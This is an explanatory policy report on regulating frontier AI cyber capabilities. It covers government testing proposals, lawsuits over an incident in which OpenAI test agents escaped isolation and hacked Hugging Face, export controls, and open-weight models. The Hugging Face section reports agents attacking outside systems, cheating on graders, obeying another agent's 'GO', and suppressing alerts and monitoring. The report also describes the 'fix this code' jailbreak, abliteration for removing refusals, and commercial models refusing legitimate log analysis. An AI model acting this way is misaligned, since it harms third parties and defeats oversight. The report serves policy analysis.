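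Both approaches assume a market of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, questions whether such a market is needed for only about five frontier developers, since government assessments might be faster and more independent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside the companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Government agencies would first define hazard levels, including for cyberattacks, and the safeguards each level requires. On-site examiners could also check the internal monitoring that CAISI and AISI cannot judge from a model alone.

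Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released a major model every three months and CAISI could finish only 12 evaluations a year, developers could release eight of the 20 models without an evaluation.

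Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is hard to show about hacking ability. A model that writes exploits makes many attacks more likely, but the government may have no evidence that anyone is about to carry out a particular one. The court hearing would still protect developers from an agency that acts on weak evidence or for political reasons, and it would keep defenders from losing a useful tool when the government blocks a release by mistake.

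Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that government testing before release should be mandatory for the most advanced models. It also calls for a debate about banning the most dangerous abilities. Microsoft didn't sign the Accord. It develops AI models and is one of the largest makers of software that attackers target, so it has more to gain than most from strict rules on other companies' models, though its arguments don't depend on that interest.

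I would expect a narrow power to delay a release to be more useful than either a veto or a bare recommendation.

A delay of a few weeks would let CAISI finish its tests and let defenders patch the flaws a model had found. If the delay proved unnecessary, it would harm the developer much less than an unnecessary ban.

OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A single law would spare developers from reporting the same incident to several agencies with different deadlines. It would also make the rules consistent for models that developers release nationwide at once.

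States worry that a weak federal law will replace their own. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general called for federal oversight of safety testing and public findings after incidents, but also asked that states keep their ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). SB 53 already offers a compromise on reporting by letting California accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict.

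The president has tried to restrain state AI regulation without Congress. In an earlier order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". By mid-June, the Associated Press had found no indication that the administration had taken a state to court over its AI law. The order does not repeal any state law, so developers still have to comply with SB 53.

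### Should developers carry the duty?

The case for putting duties on developers is mostly practical. A frontier developer can change a classifier once and protect everyone its users might have attacked, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, while a hospital can protect only itself. Developers also see patterns of misuse that no victim can see, and they have the money and staff to act on them. Lawyers and economists often favour placing responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, even if someone else is more to blame.

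Attackers are more to blame than developers. But even when courts can reach the attacker, criminal law usually applies after the damage, while a developer can refuse the attacker's request beforehand.

The argument for regulating software makers instead is that fixing a flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, whichever model they use. Safeguards on Mythos don't prevent attackers from using an open-weight model without classifiers, and much of this autumn's activity relied on cheap models and old weaknesses. Strict duties on AI developers may also make them block more legitimate work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers, but the United States has no general equivalent.

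Which duty prevents more harm depends partly on how much more damage attacks with frontier models do than other attacks. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, 20 of them with closed frontier models. Developers' safeguards stop half of those 20, and better patching stops 30% of attacks of both kinds. If every attack does the same damage, patching prevents three times as much harm as the safeguards, because it stops 30 attacks rather than ten. The two prevent equal harm if a frontier attack does six times the damage of any other, and the safeguards prevent slightly more if it does ten times the damage.

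The example assumes that both approaches work better than they do. Some attackers whom a developer turns away will succeed with another model, and patching does nothing against a zero-day until defenders learn of it. But the example does explain why people who worry about rare disasters tend to focus on developers, while those who worry about everyday ransomware focus on software makers and operators. SB 53 belongs to the first approach because its threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would have had little bearing on most of the attacks that the NCSC described in November.

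Software makers can't take full responsibility even for ordinary attacks, because many critical programs depend on volunteers who already get more vulnerability reports than they can handle. The developers whose models are producing those reports could reasonably share that responsibility. Microsoft also wants more of the AI industry to check customers' identities, and hosting providers would be obvious candidates.

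None of this reduces a developer's responsibility for guarding its model weights or controlling its own agents. A software maker can fix the flaw that an agent used to break in, but only the people running the agent can limit its access, watch what it does and shut it down.

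## Who answers when a developer's own models attack during testing?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises that OpenAI uses to measure what its models can do, and some of them looked for help on other companies' computers. "The models were told to hack," the broadcaster KQED reported, but nobody had told them to attack another company. Because the attack came from OpenAI's own testing, there was no malicious customer to suspend, and the dispute since then has been about what OpenAI owed to outsiders during its tests.

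### From first warning to public disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product. OpenAI had left out the classifiers that normally block hacking, and the isolation meant to keep the agents off the internet failed.

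The dates below come from OpenAI, except that of 7 July, which comes from a lawsuit against the company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet and exchanging messages without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage in an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking evaluations |
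| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

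Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access.

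OpenAI found no sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another, 198 (93%) were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answers they needed, but they believed that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

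California and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says in its report that an internal alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

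### Harm without a release

Most of the protections developers promise apply when a model reaches customers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and Astra, the first of these, was not involved in the incident. The government evaluation OpenAI proposed in June would take place before public release, so a model the company planned to use only internally would not receive one.

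California's SB 53 covers some internal risks by requiring large developers to assess whether their own use of a model could cause a catastrophe. But a company could plausibly conclude that it did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, which fell far short of the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

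Developers have a good reason to test models without the usual safeguards. If a classifier blocks every request for an exploit, the test reveals little about what someone who stole the weights could do. A law that required every production safeguard in every test would make danger ratings less reliable, including those used to decide whether a model needs extra protection.

A safeguard can raise an alarm without blocking anything, though. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning during many training runs, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. Still, it suggests that developers can monitor a model while measuring its full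 ability, which makes a legal duty to monitor such tests easier to justify than a duty to keep the classifiers on.

Such a duty would have to cover outside evaluators too. AISI, not Anthropic, ran the July tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Its monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

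Thirty minutes would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But the rule helps only if an alert is raised, and in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

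OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, rewarding them for stopping or asking for help when a task seems impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

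To check for progress, OpenAI added off-limits decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks and ran the test without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The test lacked those safeguards, so the figures do not describe normal use, but the July incident also happened without production safeguards.

The test is good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in this situation, but much weaker evidence that Astra would never attack an outside system. If a model makes no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a very low rate matters when a company runs many agents. About 700 took part in the July attack. If 700 agents each independently had a one in a thousand chance of attacking an outside system, there would be about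 a 50% chance that at least one would do so. A developer would need around 3,000 tests without an attempt to rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence.

A model might also behave well because it recognises the decoy, and OpenAI built the test around an incident it had already studied closely. AISI's less favourable September results for Astra are a reason not to rely on one test design. Regulators could reasonably require tests like OpenAI's before a company runs a model with its safeguards off, while still requiring monitoring.

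### California's case for foreseeable harm

State officials began investigating within weeks. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, after a coalition of states wrote to the company demanding an explanation. In September, Florida used an existing lawsuit to ask a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. California sued on 16 November.

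The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the idea that "rogue" AI caused the attack. The state relies on two general laws, one that prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and one that lets it act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share.

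The missed warnings in May are the strongest support for this theory. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response, but says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what the internal team had seen. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That reply is weakened because courts deciding whether someone was careless usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact flaw. A model built to find unknown flaws might be expected to find one in its own test environment.

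California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with its admission that the monitors were not running. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control during testing, then told investigators about more than 80. The total gives little indication of how serious the others were. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, but it had not finished its review.

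OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The AISI tests support the point that other companies' models behave this way. But if labs knew about the problem before July, that helps California show OpenAI should have expected an attack.

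The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total at most $400,000. If it instead counted each person misled by OpenAI's statements as a violation, and there were a million such people, the maximum would be $5 billion. Unless the court counts violations by the number of people misled, the order to change OpenAI's practices would matter far more than the penalties.

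### Can a company knowingly hack through a model?

California's suit avoids a problem in computer-crime law, which generally requires that a person intended or knew about the break-in. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Some of its provisions cover reckless or accidental damage, but the access must still be intentional. European Union law requires member states to make intentional hacking a crime. It also lets them hold a company liable when poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to hack for the company's benefit, but an AI model is not legally a person.

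Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit tests how broadly California's computer-crime law applies. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST argues that OpenAI caused the access and knew that its agents were out of control.

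A California law in force since January helps with part of this argument. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself in a civil case by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and plaintiffs must still prove knowledge where another statute requires it. OpenAI staff knew in May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. LASST has to persuade a court that, given this and whatever else the company knew by July, OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face.

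LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss of its own, because Hugging Face has not sued. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time diverted in this way can count as a loss, which strengthens LASST's argument. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST is seeking court orders rather than damages, and one of these would ban "knowingly" accessing other people's systems through agents. Even if LASST won, OpenAI could argue that the ban did not cover an attack nobody at the company had noticed.

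The agents' written reasoning makes it harder to decide what the developer knew. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that, prosecutors could use it as evidence of what the employee knew. But a company doesn't know what its model wrote until a person reads it or a monitor reports it. A law based only on knowledge could therefore reward developers for not checking their models' reasoning.

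A duty of care would avoid this, because failing to monitor could itself make the developer liable. Strict liability would go further by making the developer pay for the damage however careful it had been, as American courts often do when someone uses explosives. That would compensate victims like Hugging Face without a dispute over what each employee knew, and it would give developers a reason to run fewer dangerous tests. But some of those tests protect the public, and an outside evaluator with a small budget might stop running them. A duty of care seems better suited to evaluations that governments want developers to run, provided the law defines adequate monitoring.

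### Does the EU's AI Act cover testing?

The European Commission may soon have to decide whether its AI law covers such an attack. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

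Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. OpenAI's research model fits that description well, since the company never intended to release it. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did act in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

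The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it. The law requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. That wording would mean little if every internal test were exempt. The lawyers can answer that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. On that reading, the Commission could investigate GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the attack, but would have no power over the model that led it.

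The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack, so a fine for the July attack would face an obvious legal challenge. Examining how the companies have tested their models since 2 August would carry less legal risk. Even if the exclusion applies, the Act requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, so a European victim could still turn to data protection rules or national courts.

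## Does restricting one model keep the capability from attackers?

California sued OpenAI after an attack. Five months earlier, the US government had tried to prevent attacks by restricting who could use two of Anthropic's models. The restrictions lasted 18 days and are the closest thing to a test of whether controlling one company's models keeps hacking ability away from attackers.

### The June export controls

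Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

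The department used an is-informed letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

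The letter cites two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

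Both grounds assume that letting someone use Fable 5 counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto who asks the model a question gets an answer over the internet, not a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that ground. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended before a court had much time to decide.

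The government never publicly explained its reasons. According to press reports, officials feared that the jailbreak gave users Mythos's full abilities, including finding zero-days and writing exploits for them. If that had been true, a foreign intelligence service could have got those abilities from a public product, and an urgent order would have been easy to defend.

Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. An unnamed source also told Axios that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by asking a security expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat" to review Amazon's findings. None of this shows that politics decided the matter, but if politics played a part, the episode is a poor guide to how the government would treat an equally capable model from another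 company.

### What the jailbreak gave its users

The expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles. Kahn (2026) summarises her review in *‘Fix this code’*. The Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

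An attacker could use the same trick, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the jailbreak without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The classifier Anthropic added now blocks the technique almost every time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The order could have kept this ability from attackers only if they had no other way to get it. Weaker models matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that an order to Anthropic could not affect. Outside experts agreed that the ability was already widely available. SC Media reported that more than 100 of them signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that AI had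 been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that the order took good tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving.

The letter was more persuasive about Fable 5 than about Mythos 5. Its signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Stamos told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. Keeping Mythos 5 from attackers therefore mattered more than keeping Fable 5 from them, although Anthropic was already giving Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

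The department removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear which, if any, the government had demanded.

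On the public evidence, the order did little to stop attackers, because anyone who wanted what Amazon's researchers had obtained could have got it from another model the same day. A pause of a few days would still have been reasonable while officials checked a disputed report, provided the people repairing critical software kept access to Mythos 5.

### An earlier attempt to control hacking tools

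Moussouris suggested that opponents of the order print "fix this code" on T-shirts labelled as munitions, as campaigners did with encryption code in the 1990s. A closer precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States, Russia and most EU countries belong to it, but China does not. Members agree on common lists of items to control, and each applies them through its own laws.

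In December 2013 the members added controls on tools for intrusion software. Their main concern was companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

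Security researchers were alarmed because "technology" in export law includes technical know-how. If an American researcher found the flaw in a German company's hospital program, an explanation of how to exploit it might count as technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher could then need a licence to send the explanation to the only people able to fix the program. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department withdrew the draft to rewrite it. That autumn HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because the necessary licences were difficult to get.

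In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on software. Moussouris helped the US delegation negotiate these changes. The United States did not bring its version of the controls into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The exemption works because it depends on who receives the information and why. It covers a report to the hospital program's maker but not an exploit for a spyware company. A similar exemption would be harder to write for an AI model, because the developer often cannot tell why someone wants code fixed. Trusted access programmes try to solve this by checking users before they make requests.

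The control also depends on the governments that issue the licences, since it stops only the exports they want to stop. Israel is not a member but follows the arrangement's lists, and it licensed exports of Pegasus, spyware that several governments used against journalists and activists.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Chinese developers do not need an American licence to publish their models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems are formidable in areas such as coding and reasoning. If one of them decided to keep a dangerous model private, attackers could wait for another to publish a similar one.

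Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers and remove its refusals. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's activations when it refuses with those when it complies, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress that pattern. This takes far less computing power than training a model.

Often an attacker doesn't even need to do that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit as an agent. Its training had made it better at recognising malicious wording than at recognising dangerous tasks.

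The table shows the main measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. They come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's assessment, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (published by the research group Epoch AI), and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026).

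| Measured by | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
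| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 to 5 months |

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Its December result comes from three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The best closed models have also improved since June. OpenAI's Astra models have completed a network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete.

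A constant gap in months does not mean a constant gap in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and open-weight models trail by *L* months, the best closed models can handle tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for *d* and a gap of five months, the ratio is about two. But both kinds of model keep improving, so what an attacker can download also doubles in power every few months. A hospital has to defend itself against what the attacker can download, however far ahead the closed models are.

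Moonshot AI's models show how quickly this can change. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, is the same base model with much more training. Anyone with enough computing power could try to train published weights further in the same way.

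*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This is a more serious precaution than refusal training, but the model still did as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. The two findings are compatible because an attacker can also use stolen passwords and configuration mistakes to get through a network.

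Price matters to criminals too. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 120 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't get as far on each attempt, but that matters less to a ransomware gang that will take any victim than to a spy agency with one target.

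### What attackers can do with these models, and what they use

The most direct evidence about real software comes from Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). It tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws during the patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so anyone can read a fix before the next version ships. GLM-5.3 read the fixes, worked out the flaws they repaired, and built a web page that could steal a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

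The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12. For the most recent versions, the model combined two flaws, one it had learned about from a fix and another that was unpublished. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which has since fixed it. No provider they used blocked the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

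The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner with $1,000 could not simply repeat it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite comparable spending. But criminals can share tools once somebody has built them, and the researchers noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro might do better.

Anthropic has also studied GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or lawmakers distrust open-weight models. However, CAISI had reached a similar view of GLM-5.3's ability twelve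 days earlier, rating it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

It is harder to establish what attackers use. Britain's NCSC said the autumn's attackers used cheap open models or access to commercial models from illegal resellers, but it gave no figures for either. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, even though Anthropic could monitor and ban the group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese groups used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and wants the US government to buy more of it, so its warnings need independent support.

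Public cases probably make closed models look more important to attackers than they are, because Anthropic can find an attacker in its own logs and publish a report, while nobody has comparable logs for a model running on the attacker's own computers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is the main attraction of running a model locally. Criminal groups rarely depend on one difficult task, so they might gain more from a private, fairly capable assistant at every stage of an attack than from a stronger one that a developer can switch off. This fits the NCSC's description of an autumn in which attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses faster. Restricting the strongest closed models would have made little difference to attacks of that kind.

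### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also copy some of a stronger closed model's ability through distillation. It sends that model a very large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires accounts, which the developer can open under false names or buy from resellers, but not the model's weights. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

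The US government considers distillation an important reason why Chinese models are catching up. In September, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Stopping it would slow Chinese companies a great deal only if they depend on it.

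A distilled model learns only from answers its developer can get from another model. If Fable 5's classifiers send every request for an exploit to a weaker model, a model distilled from the answers learns little about writing exploits. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models on exploits in July. If so, safeguards on closed models keep dangerous answers out of competitors' training data as well as away from criminals.

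That benefit may not last, because developers can train the ability directly. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hacking suits this training because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from its own attempts without a stronger model to imitate. The White House argued in an April memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

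### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its full ability without waiting for open-weight models to catch up, and can run it without classifiers or account checks. The most valuable targets may be versions that companies use only internally, since some have not been trained to refuse harmful requests and others have extra training in dangerous skills for research.

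RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels for protecting model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and malicious employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in the spring of 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. On that estimate, a ransomware gang would probably fail to steal Mythos, but a determined intelligence service might succeed.

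The article points to several lapses at Anthropic in the spring. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor, a badly configured website system leaked information about the model, and the company published Claude Code's source code by mistake. Nobody stole weights in any of these incidents, and weights may be much better protected than a website. But the lapses suggest that a company holding something extremely valuable can still make ordinary mistakes.

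Companies can help protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy three terabytes of weights in less than seven hours. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take about five weeks, giving the company much longer to notice. Anthropic already uses such limits. Level 4 requires building them into the hardware, where an intruder who has taken over the software cannot turn them off.

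*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends giving the strongest protection first to internal models that are more dangerous than anything the company sells. Starting there is sensible because strict security slows down everyone who works under it, and researchers may look for ways around awkward systems. Level 5 would probably need government help, since few companies can defend themselves alone against another country's best spies.

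If open-weight models really are about five months behind, securing a restricted model against theft mostly preserves that five-month lead. The lead is still very valuable because those are the months when the fewest people have repaired the flaws that a new model can find. Good security also keeps the model from a state that would use it secretly, whereas defenders at least know what attackers can download when a company publishes weights.

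### The case for open weights

People who publish or use open-weight models argue that restricting the best tools leaves most defenders worse off. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few companies with closed models.

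A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records and details of unpatched flaws never leave the building. It can adapt the model to its own equipment and pays only for computing. Nobody else can later change or withdraw its copy. AISI, which also warns about the risks of open weights, lists most of these benefits and adds that some safety research, including its own, needs access to weights.

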